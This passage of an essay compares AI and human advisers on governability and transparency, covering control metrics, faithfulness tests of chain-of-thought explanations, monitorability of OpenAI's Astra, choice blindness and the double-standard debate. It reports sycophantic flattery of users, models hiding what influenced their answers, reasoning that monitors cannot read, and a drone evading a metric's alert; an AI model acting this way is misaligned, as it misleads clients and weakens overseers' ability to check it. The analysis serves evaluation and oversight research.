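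Sahoo illustrates the score with an invented mission in which an enemy feeds false data to surveillance drones. The commander tells them to ignore a supposed target, but one drone moves only 40% of its sensor time away from it. The overall score falls from 0.92 at the start to 0.58, at which point the drones may take only reversible actions.

In this example, the drone's ratio of 0.4 is below the minimum of 0.6 that Sahoo would require for certification. But the score is the ratio divided by that minimum, which gives 0.67, and the alert for this metric sounds only when the score falls below 0.6. The drone could therefore mostly ignore an order without setting off this metric's alert. The 0.58 came from the metric for beliefs.

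Nobody has yet shown that the Control Quality Score predicts whether people can control a real system, and Sahoo acknowledges that the metrics need calibrating against evidence. The tests of adherence to written standards are better validated, because Guo and Wolfe checked their grading instructions against human verdicts on sample answers to each prompt. That check supports the grading, but it doesn't show that a model with a high score will behave well with real users over long conversations.

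### Obedience and independent advice

The Control Quality Score also falls when an agent's beliefs differ from the operator's. It should fall when a drone has accepted false data. But if a general is sure that a bridge is undefended and his adviser has good evidence that it is defended, her disagreement also lowers the score, and she could raise it by agreeing with him. Sahoo does want agents to flag such disagreements and present their evidence before they defer to the operator, but a disagreement lowers the score whichever of them is wrong.

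The sycophantic GPT-4o had a similar problem. Users had in effect directed the model with their ratings. It responded very well, giving them more of what they rated highly, and its advice got worse as a result.

A principal should be able to set the goal and limits of the advice, but her hopes shouldn't change the adviser's view of the facts. For example, an adviser has a reason to suggest something other than surgery if the patient can't take six weeks off work, but not if she only says she hopes she won't need surgery. A tester could add each kind of statement to the same cases, after a doctor has confirmed that the limit should change the advice and the hope shouldn't. The invented results below show what the tester might find.

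| | Advice changes after a relevant limit | Advice changes after a stated hope |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser E | 85% of cases | 5% of cases |
| Adviser F | 90% of cases | 60% of cases |

F would score higher than E on a test of obedience alone, but E is the better adviser. The same test would work on human advisers, who may also slant their advice to please a client or minister.

An adviser may instead be too obedient to its provider. Suppose a bank tells its chatbot to recommend the bank's own funds and never mention cheaper ones. If the chatbot always complies, and the bank can correct it within an hour, it would score perfectly for direction and correction, but the bank's clients would be worse off. A test like SpecEval's can't detect this because it takes the provider's own rules as the standard. Anyone measuring governability therefore has to state who is directing and correcting the adviser.

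Fiduciary duty was designed for this situation. A planner who receives the bank's instruction has a duty to her clients that her employer can't order her to ignore, and she can refuse, resign or report the bank. The misconduct study shows that this protection is far from complete, but the bank still has to find staff who will follow the instruction, whereas it only has to instruct a chatbot once. The nearest equivalent to fiduciary duty in OpenAI's Model Spec is its ranking of rules, which stops a business that builds on a model from overriding the highest-ranked ones. This protects clients from the business, but it depends on OpenAI writing good rules and training its models to follow them.

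An adviser can also be hard to remove because people depend on it. Suppose every clinic in a region has used the same AI adviser for five years and has let its telephone nurses go. Each clinic can still cancel its contract in a day, but none can do so safely. A town's only doctor, or an aide who alone understands the pension system, may be just as hard to remove. In such cases, the formal right to remove an adviser is a poor measure of governability. It is better to measure how much worse decisions become when the adviser is unavailable. A clinic could test this by working without the AI one day a month, which would also keep its staff in practice. Any substitute must be independent of the original adviser, because a second chatbot built on the same model would probably share the fault that made the first one unusable.

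### Who should do the governing

Principals are the natural people to set goals, because they know what they want and live with the result. They can also stop listening at any time. But most can't tell when advice is wrong, and few have any power over the provider. A patient with a chatbot subscription, for example, can't write a deadline for answering complaints into the contract the way the Pentagon can with a supplier.

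Providers are best placed to correct errors because only they can change every copy of a model they host, but they shouldn't be the sole judges of what counts as an error. OpenAI released the sycophantic update partly because users liked it, and a company that earns money from satisfied users will face that temptation again. OpenAI's decision to shelve Astra shows that a provider can hold back a product when its own tests go badly, but OpenAI made that decision itself, using a standard it had set.

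Only the state can force a provider to withdraw an adviser or compensate third parties. The US Food and Drug Administration can order recalls, require changes to labels and withdraw permission to sell a device. Rost rates its regime for AI medical devices as strong on accountability. He finds that several jurisdictions have restricted or dropped the formulas that advise judges on sentencing, but that no single authority is responsible for all such formulas. The ratings are Rost's own judgements, and he presents the patterns in them as hypotheses. In these two cases, at least, the main difference in accountability is in the institutions, since people can examine and correct both kinds of system.

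A government with power over advisers may also abuse it. A ministry that can order a chatbot to correct a drug dose could also order it to praise the ministry's pension reform, and millions of people would hear the new advice the next day. To do the same through human advisers, the ministry would have to persuade or threaten thousands of professionals, some of whom would refuse and say so in public. This risk is a strong reason to limit the state's role to minimum standards, compulsory withdrawal of dangerous advisers and compensation for harm, with courts able to review each order. Within those limits, principals would set the goals of the advice and providers would have to correct its errors.

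## Transparency: what can be learned about an adviser and its reasons

Somebody has to notice an adviser's error before a provider can correct it or a court can order compensation for it. How soon anyone notices depends partly on what outsiders can see. They may want to know whom the adviser serves, how it works in general, why it gave a particular piece of advice, and how its past advice turned out.

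| | Human financial planner | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Interests | Who pays her, and whether she earns commission | Who owns it, and what instructions a business has added to it |
| Methods | Her training and the guidelines she follows | Its training data, code and written rules |
| Reasons | Why she recommended this fund to this client | Why it gave this answer to this prompt |
| Record | Her past clients' results and complaints | The results of earlier advice from the same version |

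An adviser may be open about one of these but not another. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data, code and weights of its model OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, so outsiders can learn a great deal about its methods. But *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) found that when a suggestion planted in a question changed the model's answer, the text of the answer mentioned the suggestion only 1.3% of the time. A patient could download all the published material for such a model and still not learn that a remark in her own message had changed its advice.

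A client can also learn less from an AI adviser's good record than from a human's, because the AI's maker can replace the model overnight. A surgeon's twenty years of good results were all achieved by the same person, whereas a chatbot's results from last year may come from a model that is no longer in use, even if the chatbot's name hasn't changed.

### Grading transparency for different audiences

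In March 2022 the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, published a standard for measuring transparency, the *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022). *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) had described the draft a year earlier. The draft covers software such as chatbots as well as robots. To count as transparent, information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's actions, and presented in a form meaningful to the recipient.

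Different people need different information, so the standard grades a system separately for five audiences, each on a scale from 0 to 5. The public needs to know at least that it is dealing with a machine. Safety certifiers need to see how the maker tested the system and, at higher levels, the source code and details of the training data. Lawyers and expert witnesses also need evidence about the maker, such as whether it assessed the product's ethical risks. The table shows the levels for users and accident investigators, in the shortened version for robots that Winfield and colleagues took from the draft.

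| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during the accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | Answers to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
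| 4 | Answers to "what would you do if…?" | A log that also gives the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

For investigators, each level includes the ones below it. For users it doesn't, so a robot could answer "why" questions without having a manual.

A system complies with the draft standard if it reaches level 1 for a single audience. A company could therefore call its product compliant because it comes with a manual, even if the product keeps no log for accident investigators. Winfield and colleagues consider such a claim misleading and want companies to list the levels for every audience. How high each level should be depends on the risks. In one of their examples, a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals doesn't need to log its reasons because it has few behaviours and doesn't learn, neither of which is true of a chatbot that recommends drug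 doses.

The scale fits human advisers fairly well. A patient can ask her doctor "Why?" and "What would you do if I were pregnant?", and an investigator can read the doctor's notes, which usually give some reasons. When Winfield and colleagues wrote, levels 3 and 4 for users were beyond the state of the art in robotics. Today's chatbots answer both kinds of question fluently. But a system can reach those levels just by offering explanations. The draft's definition also requires the explanations to be honest and to concern the real causes, and a tester has to check both separately. The user levels also leave out who pays the adviser.

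### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced the advice. Testers can't look this up, so they introduce a cause themselves and check whether the explanation mentions it.

1. Put a case to the adviser and record the advice.
2. Put the same case again with a hint that favours a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor who is an expert in this subject believes the answer is C."
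3. Keep only the cases in which the advice switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the explanation in those cases mentions the hint.

Faithfulness = cases where the hint changed the advice and the explanation mentions it / all cases where the hint changed the advice

Suppose the hint changes 40 of 100 answers, and the explanation mentions it in 10 of those 40. Then 25% of the explanations tested are faithful. The other 60 cases are excluded because the hint didn't affect those answers, so an explanation that leaves it out isn't omitting a cause.

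The remaining 30 answers changed because of a hint that the adviser never mentioned. That number matters to clients as much as the percentage does. An adviser who follows a hint in two of 100 cases and mentions it in neither scores 0%, but misleads far fewer clients than the adviser who scores 25%.

Some answers would have changed without any hint, since AI advice varies between runs. If 6 answers in 100 change when the tester repeats a four-option question, about 2 of them will switch to the hinted option by chance. The tester can estimate this share by running the version without the hint twice. An adviser could also pass the test just by listing every fact in the case as a reason, so the tester should count how often the explanation cites the hint when the answer didn't change.

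*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Explanations always leave something out. If a colleague's remark makes a doctor look again at a patient's thyroid results, and the results convince her, she can honestly cite the results alone. The patient would probably still want to know about the remark, because the advice would have been different without it. A low score is therefore good evidence that explanations are incomplete, but weaker evidence that the reasons they give are false.

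### Results for AI reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that these models mentioned hints in the prompt that had influenced their answers significantly more often than ordinary models, even after allowing for false positives.

Young has since tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. He asked each one 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints favouring the same wrong answer. The five text hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the written reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

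Those figures depend heavily on the judge. Young's second method searched the reasoning for keywords and sent only the unmatched cases to a panel of three models. It gave 82.6% overall and changed the ranking. Qwen3.5-27B rose from seventh place to first, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think fell from third to ninth. For the hint about the professor, the second method gave 97.3% and the first gave 53.9%, probably because a keyword search accepts any mention of the professor, while the first method's judge had to decide whether the answer depended on his opinion.

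Models that acknowledge hints at similar rates can also differ in how often unacknowledged hints change their answers. MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 73% and 68% of the hints that changed their answers. But hints changed Qwen's answers more than twice as often, so unacknowledged hints changed roughly 14% of its answers to questions with hints, compared with 5% of MiniMax's.

By the Claude judge's count, models were most open about hints that involved breaking rules, such as a stolen answer key (79.4%). They were least open when the hint claimed that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation (35.5%). This second kind of hint is more like ordinary advising, because clients often mention what an adviser told them before.

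The final answers revealed much less than the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the hint was mentioned in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in the final answer in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement. That may be too strong, since the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and a reply that gives only a letter leaves out everything else too, not just the hint. The gap still matters for advice because most clients read only the final answer.

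OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the company's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a person or program can tell what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the decline appeared even when nobody had asked the model to hide anything, mostly because Astra tends to write shorter and less informative reasoning. Most of the difference disappeared when Astra wrote longer reasoning.

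In the system card's results for health questions that came with a patient's opinion, Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, which helps the patient. But Astra's written reasoning was less revealing than Sol's, even when it was long, which makes the model harder to monitor.

Fortune (2026) reports that Astra does part of its reasoning in a form other than natural language, and that OpenAI researchers said they had limited this. Nobody can check that part by reading it. This decline in monitorability leaves people with less evidence when they check how the model behaves, but it doesn't mean that the model behaves worse. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

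### How well people know their own reasons

Psychologists ran a version of the hint test on people decades ago. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts that people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but no one mentioned position as a reason, and they described differences in the stockings instead. Position served as the hint, but the experiment couldn't show which people position had influenced, because some would have chosen the rightmost pair anyway.

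Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues later asked people to choose between photographs of faces, secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other one, and asked for the reasons. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made, an effect known as choice blindness. When the researchers reversed people's answers to moral and political questions, people noticed 33% to 50% of the reversals. A fluent, sincere explanation is therefore weak evidence that a person knows what led her to a recommendation.

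More recent work has found more evidence of self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices, either between homes to rent or between films. The options differed in nine attributes, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. Afterwards, people stated how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these stated weights with the weights that best explained their choices. The five studies had 1,144 participants in all.

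The average correlation between stated and inferred weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two main studies about homes and 0.57 in the one about films. Excluding the many people who had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, lowered the correlations only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Other participants saw all of someone's choices and were paid for guessing that person's weights correctly. They were less accurate than the person who had chosen, so people seem to know something about their reasons that an observer can't work out from their behaviour. People were much less accurate about how they had combined the attributes, for example whether they had weighed them all or taken a short cut.

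Morris and colleagues criticise older studies of such choices for assuming that everyone weighs every attribute and relying on small groups of students. But the old and new results can both be right. People may know fairly well how much they care about the things they are consciously comparing, yet fail to notice an influence they wouldn't accept as a reason, such as an item's position on a table. A doctor could report accurately how much a patient's age counted, without knowing that the previous patient's complaint had made her more cautious.

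The participants were members of the public choosing for themselves, so these correlations may not hold for professionals advising others. The method would still work for professionals, because a researcher could infer a doctor's weights from her referrals, as in the lens model, and compare them with the weights she says she uses.

### People and models on similar tests

Morris also worked on a counterpart for language models. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose as 100 imaginary people would, each with random preferences about one kind of purchase. The training examples showed only the choices, not the preference weights behind them. The researchers then asked the models for the weights in separate conversations, so that the models couldn't infer them by looking back at their earlier choices.

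The correlation between the weights the models stated and the weights that best explained their choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. After training on examples of correct reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for imaginary people whose weights had not appeared in those examples. Versions of the models without the preference training could barely guess the weights, so common sense doesn't explain the result.

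The models' 0.54 is not directly comparable with the human averages of 0.57 to 0.86, because the researchers calculated those figures differently. Morris and colleagues also give a pooled measure, closer to the one used for the models, which ranges from 0.52 to 0.74. The people were reporting their own preferences just after making 100 choices, while the models were reporting preferences that the researchers had recently given them. At most, the two studies suggest that older models and ordinary people know their own weights about equally well, and current models might do better or worse.

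Wu gave people and models similar tests of choice blindness. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and chose the better one. In four trials per person, Wu then presented the rejected response as the person's choice and asked them to justify it. Participants missed 91% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Some may have noticed without saying so, since 40% showed some form of awareness of the swaps.

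Wu then told 15 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. The models did much better than the people, but they could still read their earlier answer and reasons in the conversation, while the people had only their memories. A fairer test would let people look back at their notes too. When the earlier answer was only a label, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still caught nearly every error.

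Giving doctors and models the same hint test would be a closer match. Because doctors remember cases, the researcher would need to give the hint to one group of doctors and withhold it from another. In the invented results below, the hint favours hospital admission.

| | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100 | 100 |
| Recommend admission | 10 | 40 |
| Recommend admission and mention the hint | – | 10 |

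If the groups are alike and the hint dissuades nobody from recommending admission, it changed the advice of about 30 doctors, but nobody knows which 30 of the 40 they were. The share of those 30 who gave faithful explanations could be anywhere from 0%, if the ten doctors who mentioned the hint would have recommended admission anyway, to 33% (10/30), if the hint changed the advice of all ten. With a model, the tester can narrow this range considerably by running the same case repeatedly with and without the hint and comparing the answers.

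### What outsiders can check in an AI adviser

Rerunning a case with one fact changed gives evidence about the adviser's reasons that doesn't depend on its explanations. Complete logs and examining the model's internals can provide more evidence, but fewer people have access to those.

| Evidence | AI adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| The same case with one fact changed | Anyone who can send the prompt again | Hard to get from one person, who may remember the case |
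| A complete log | The user has the conversation, and the provider can keep the rest | Notes, which the adviser writes herself |
| Internal workings | Anyone, if the developer has published the weights; otherwise the developer and those it admits | Almost nobody |

Rerunning can reveal whose interests an adviser serves. Suppose a bank's chatbot recommends the bank's own fund, which charges 1.2% a year, over a rival's similar fund at 0.3%, and explains that the bank's fund is better managed. A client can test this explanation without seeing the bank's instructions to the chatbot, by swapping the two names, leaving everything else unchanged and asking ten times. If the chatbot now recommends the cheaper fund, which carries the bank's name, every time, the chatbot is almost certainly choosing by name.

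Changing one fact at a time can miss a cause when another cause is enough by itself. For example, a chatbot may send a patient to hospital because she has both chest pain and low oxygen. If either alone would lead to this advice, removing one leaves the advice unchanged, and neither seems to matter. The tester therefore also has to remove both together. The provider may update the model between runs, so the tester should run the original and altered cases on the same day.

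Providers decide how much of the log outsiders see. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra, the summaries of the model's reasoning that users can request were often missing. The system card reports that up to 80% were missing in some long tests. The institute warned that this could undermine monitoring by anyone who relies on the summaries. However, a full log may contain private information about the client, and Winfield and colleagues note that transparency can conflict with privacy and security.

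Access to a model's internal workings currently helps specialists more than clients. Plunkett and colleagues say researchers are only beginning to work out what individual parts of these networks do. The people who drafted the IEEE standard debated whether a system is transparent if outsiders can inspect every part of it but can't understand the resulting behaviour. Someone deciding whether to have an operation would learn more from asking the model again a few times, leaving out her own opinion, than from a file containing billions of numbers.

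Researchers can use the same method on human advisers, but each comparison takes two appointments. They could send two trained clients to the same planner with stories that differ in a single fact, then compare her recommendations.

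## Whether AI should be held to a higher standard than human advisers

Doctors and chatbots both give explanations that can leave out what led to their advice, but many proposed rules demand full explanations only from AI. In 2018, for example, a House of Lords committee said nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system can fully explain its decisions. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) calls this a double standard.

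### The double standard argument

A critic of theirs, Hill (2024), in *Against the double standard argument in AI ethics*, sets out the argument in three steps:

1. An opaque AI system is no less transparent than a person who makes the same kind of decision.
2. If so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from the AI system.
3. The demand is therefore a mistake.

An AI system is opaque when nobody can follow how it gets from its input to its output. The argument is about decisions such as bail and loans, but it also applies to advice, since clients want to know the reasons for a recommendation.

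Hill's version is starker than the original. Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation, but they object to rules that treat a system's internal workings as the ideal explanation, because nobody asks a judge for a scan of her brain. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night, a scientist could describe the chemistry or organisation of her brain, while a friend would say she is saving for a house. The friend explains Mary's behaviour by her beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. AI systems can provide similar explanations. An insurer's program could show a driver that she would have paid the lowest price if she had done less of her driving at night.

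*Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) criticises current policy, arguing that explanation rules should not hold AI to an unrealistic standard when nobody requires human decisions to be fully explainable.

### Why human experts seem easier to understand

People may ask more of AI partly because they overestimate how well they understand human experts. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) reports three experiments with about 400 online participants each. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how well they understood how a human expert or an algorithm does a task. The tasks were judging whether a defendant will reoffend, assessing video interviews with job applicants, and diagnosing disease from MRI scans. Half of the participants first had to explain the process in detail.

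| Expert | Rated at once: human | Rated at once: algorithm | Explained first: human | Explained first: algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Participants who rated their understanding immediately thought they understood the human much better than the AI. Among those who first tried to explain the process, the gap was close to zero for the judge and less than half as large for the recruiter.

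This seems to happen because people assume experts think as they do. In another experiment, participants rated their understanding before and after explaining how a judge predicts reoffending. Their ratings fell by 1.38 points if the researchers had told them that ordinary people find such predictions easy, but by only 0.48 if told that people find them hard. When the predictions came from an algorithm, what the researchers had told participants made no significant difference to the drop.

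These results undermine one reason for stricter rules on AI, the feeling that human experts are easier to understand. But they don't show that experts and algorithms are equally opaque, because the participants were describing work they don't do. A radiologist might explain her own work well. People may also have better reasons to trust experts. In *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms* (2022), Emma Young points out that judges have come through years of training and competition. She adds that a solid track record could similarly reassure people about an algorithm.

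### Whether people and AI are equally opaque

Neither people nor models give reliable accounts of what influenced their advice. Outsiders can rerun a case through a chatbot far more easily than through a doctor, but a chatbot's track record, unlike a doctor's, may cover more than one model. The claim that AI is at least as transparent as people is therefore true for some advisers and measures but not others.

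Peters argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (2022) that such comparisons overlook what people do after they give a reason. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. She may be wrong about her motive, but colleagues will criticise her if she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, so she tends to apply the rule she stated. Her explanation therefore predicts her later decisions better than it explains the first one.

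Later choice blindness experiments support this. People who had defended a face they hadn't chosen tended to pick that face when asked again. In a political version, researchers misled people about how they had rated a policy statement. Many accepted the reversed view, and the change lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

The AI explanations that Peters discusses come from a second program, which builds a simple approximation of an opaque model but can't influence that model. Suppose the model predicts reoffending from ethnicity, but the second program reports that the model uses age, because age and ethnicity are correlated in the data. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices the error.

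A chatbot uses the same model to write both its advice and its explanation. The explanation stays in the conversation and can affect what the model writes next, though a new conversation may start without it. A tester could measure how consistently a chatbot or a doctor follows a stated reason by asking for the reason and then presenting new cases where that reason should determine the answer.

Peters also treats the rarity of complaints about inconsistency as a sign that people mostly act in line with the reasons they give. This is weak evidence, because inconsistency often goes unnoticed. The software developers who gave very different estimates for the same task on different days probably heard few complaints, since few people would have compared the estimates. However, Peters argues only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than AI decisions.

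Human advisers also work within institutions, and the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argues that professional norms and outside checks can make up for individuals' poor knowledge of their own reasons. Zerilli and colleagues had already argued in 2019 that such checks are limited. Appeal courts, for instance, are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. Groups can also accept an empty reason. In a classic experiment, people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue when the person said "because I have to make copies" than when the person gave no reason. In any case, a hospital could have a committee review both an AI adviser's recommendations and a doctor's.

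### Whether equal transparency would be enough

Hill accepts for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people, but he finds what remains hidden in AI more worrying. Human brains evolved slowly and in similar environments, so he considers their hidden processes stable, uniform and fairly safe. AI systems change quickly and differ in their data and goals, so they could discriminate in ways that no human has and hide it behind plausible explanations. He also cites the fear that an AI system might carry out its instructions in a strange and catastrophic way that no human would choose. He doesn't consider this a double standard, because he would be just as wary of a new kind of human who changed as fast and was as hard to predict.

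The best reply is that explanations aren't the only protection against strange behaviour. A hospital can keep using one version of a model, test it on thousands of cases and limit the questions it answers. Opaque human reasoning is also less safe than Hill suggests. Intensive care doctors, for example, kept up strict blood sugar control for years after a trial had found it harmful. But his objection still applies to very rare errors, which testing can miss, and to models that providers update often.

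Peters adds that experts' intuitions often have respectable origins. A doctor may have forgotten why a certain rash worries her, but she once learned the reason from teachers who could defend it. Training can also pass on prejudices, as he acknowledges, so a hunch still needs checking against results.

Two other philosophers, Günther and Kasirzadeh, defend a higher standard of transparency for AI in two kinds of situation. One is when only the design explains what went wrong. On Lion Air Flight 610, a faulty sensor fed the wrong angle to the software that stabilised the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed and killed 189 people. Saying that the software "believed" the nose was too high is accurate, but to prevent another crash, engineers need to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor. They can also change software much more easily than a brain, and Günther and Kasirzadeh think this control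 makes people more responsible for what algorithms do.

In the other situation, an algorithm has no reasons that people could understand. An image classifier might detect dogs by multiplying and dividing the colour values of scattered pixels, which matches no human belief about dogs. Because no intentional explanation is available, the classifier can be explained only by its design.

The crash is a good argument for giving investigators access to the design, but a passenger would gain little from the same access. If an algorithm has no intelligible reasons, a description of its design may not explain an individual recommendation either. Such a system may need more testing or a narrower use, but nobody can provide an explanation that doesn't exist. Günther and Kasirzadeh themselves treat the higher standard as a default that can be set aside if its drawbacks are too great.

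Another argument is that people are owed reasons for decisions that affect their vital interests, so AI in high-stakes uses must be explainable to be legitimate. For example, someone refused a disability benefit may want to know whether the official considered her illness, even if the refusal was correct. Da Silva (2023) describes this argument in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* and replies by defending at least lower-risk uses of unexplainable AI in health, provided that it passes rigorous performance tests.

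The argument is strong, but it applies just as much to human officials, so it supports a high standard for everyone rather than a higher one for AI. It also has less force when the person affected makes the decision herself. A patient can ignore a chatbot's advice, but a benefit claimant can't ignore the decision of an official who follows such advice.

### Reliability and governability

People apply a double standard to reliability too. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* reports a survey of a Copenhagen hospital's radiology department, conducted after an AI system there misclassified a patient's knee osteoarthritis. Staff said they would accept errors in 11.3% of cases from humans but only 6.8% from AI. A hospital that strictly applied these limits would reject an AI system with a 9% error rate and keep a human with an 11% rate, resulting in 20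 extra errors per 1,000 patients. The survey covered one department and a low-risk task, so the figures may not apply elsewhere.

Holding AI advisers to a stricter standard than human advisers needs a better reason than the fact that an AI made the error. Scale is one such reason, since a single AI adviser may serve millions of people, and its errors are correlated. Zerilli and colleagues answer that some humans have comparable reach, such as supreme court judges, whose rulings bind a whole country. They think the standard should rise with the stakes, whether a human or an AI makes the decision. By that rule, a chatbot used by millions should meet a higher standard than a village doctor, and so should a committee that writes national treatment guidelines.

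They also make an exception, arguing that a stricter standard would probably be justified if AI could become much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, because there would be little reason to adopt AI that fell short of that. This argument leaves out price and availability. An AI adviser that is only as good as a nurse could still help a patient at night when no nurse is available.

Whether a standard for AI is higher depends on what AI is compared with. *The Allure of Simplicity* describes the argument that medical AI should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. A new drug usually has to go through controlled trials before doctors can prescribe it, but new doctors don't have to go through such trials before they treat patients. Treating AI like a drug therefore requires more evidence of its effects on patients than treating it like a doctor.

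Governability is a different problem, because nobody can fine, disgrace or imprison a model. Zerilli and colleagues consider this no reason to require more transparency, since punishment exists to correct human motives that machines lack. This is their weakest reply, because the company behind a model has motives, such as keeping users happy, and courts order payments to compensate victims as well as to punish. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that judges' decisions can be appealed and that judges can be held responsible for gross errors, and asks what happens when an AI arbiter's judgment is flawed. The law could make the provider answerable, as the Canadian tribunal did with Air Canada. AI may therefore need extra rules just to give its clients the protection that a doctor's patients already have.

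### The cost of waiting

Strict rules also harm the people who get worse advice, or none, while an AI adviser is held back. Suppose a clinic's doctors recommend the wrong level of care to 10% of patients, and an AI adviser would do so for 5%. Another 200 people can't get an appointment, and 30% of them choose the wrong level of care on their own.

| | Errors without the AI | Errors with the AI | Errors avoided |
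|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people who can see a doctor | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 people who can't | 60 | 10 | 50 |

A regulator that compared the AI only with doctors would miss half the benefit. The table's figures depend on everyone following the advice and on the AI doing as well with real patients as in tests. In the British trial with the public, people who used chatbots did no better than those who used their usual sources, so the relevant error rate is the one measured when patients use the adviser.

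Evidence that algorithms outperform people also varies by task. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on judges. In one study, judges struggled especially with high-risk defendants, and even a model trained to predict the judges' own decisions did better at reducing crime. Another study found clear gains from replacing judges' decisions only where the judges made systematic mistakes. The benefit of replacing all their decisions depended on assumptions about policy preferences. The bail formula tested in Dane County, by contrast, was harsher than the judge. A government that holds back an algorithm could therefore lose a lot or nothing, depending on the algorithm.

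Bonezzi and colleagues conclude that demanding more transparency from more accurate algorithms may be "detrimental to social welfare". Emma Young finds this fair but stresses that it holds only if the algorithms are more accurate, which their developers have to prove for each use.

### An accurate adviser that can't explain itself

Suppose a developer has proved that a clinic's AI adviser errs half as often as the available doctor, even when real patients use it, but the adviser can't give a faithful reason for its advice. Holm (2023) describes two positions that would require different things of the clinic. On the Explanation View, which Holm defends, clinicians must have access to an explanation of why a system produced its output. On the Validation View, the system need only have passed established tests of safety and reliability.

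| Position | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Zerilli and colleagues | Use the AI if its reasons are as good as the doctor's, with close monitoring of both |
| Hill | Wait for more transparency, or for evidence that its hidden processes are stable and safe |
| Günther and Kasirzadeh | Open the design to inspection unless the cost is too high |
| Peters | Tell patients that the AI's stated reasons don't bind it, and weigh the trust this may cost |
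| People are owed reasons | Don't use it for high-stakes decisions about others |
| Explanation View | Clinicians shouldn't rely on it |
| Validation View | Use it once it has passed the tests |

For a patient choosing her own care, the Validation View gives the best answer. A faithful explanation would help her if it let her catch a mistake, but explanations made no significant difference on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. Halving the errors is a much larger and more certain benefit. If she can't see a doctor at all, denying her the AI adviser because it can't explain its advice would leave her with worse advice and still no explanation.

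But the comparison should also account for how much harm the errors do. If the AI errs half as often but its average error does more than twice as much harm, patients are better off with the doctor. The clinic should therefore test for severe errors separately, and repeat the tests whenever the provider changes the model. The provider should also have to compensate patients whom the AI harms, as a negligent doctor would.

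The answer changes if the same advice goes to an official who decides whether the patient gets a benefit. The patient can't refuse the decision, and without the real reason she can't show that it rests on a mistake about her. The official should therefore have to reach and defend a decision on grounds the patient can check, even if this loses some of the AI's accuracy. In both cases, the AI shouldn't present an invented reason as the real one, because a patient may trust the AI as she would trust a doctor who expects to be held to what they say.

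## Disclosure that lets people compare advisers

A patient choosing between a chatbot and a telephone advice line would want to know how often each is wrong, but almost nobody can tell her. *The Market for 'Lemons'* (1970), by the economist George Akerlof, explains how this kind of ignorance damages a market, using the example of used cars. Buyers who can't recognise lemons (cars with hidden defects) will pay only the price of an average car, so the owners of sound cars stop selling and the lemons remain.

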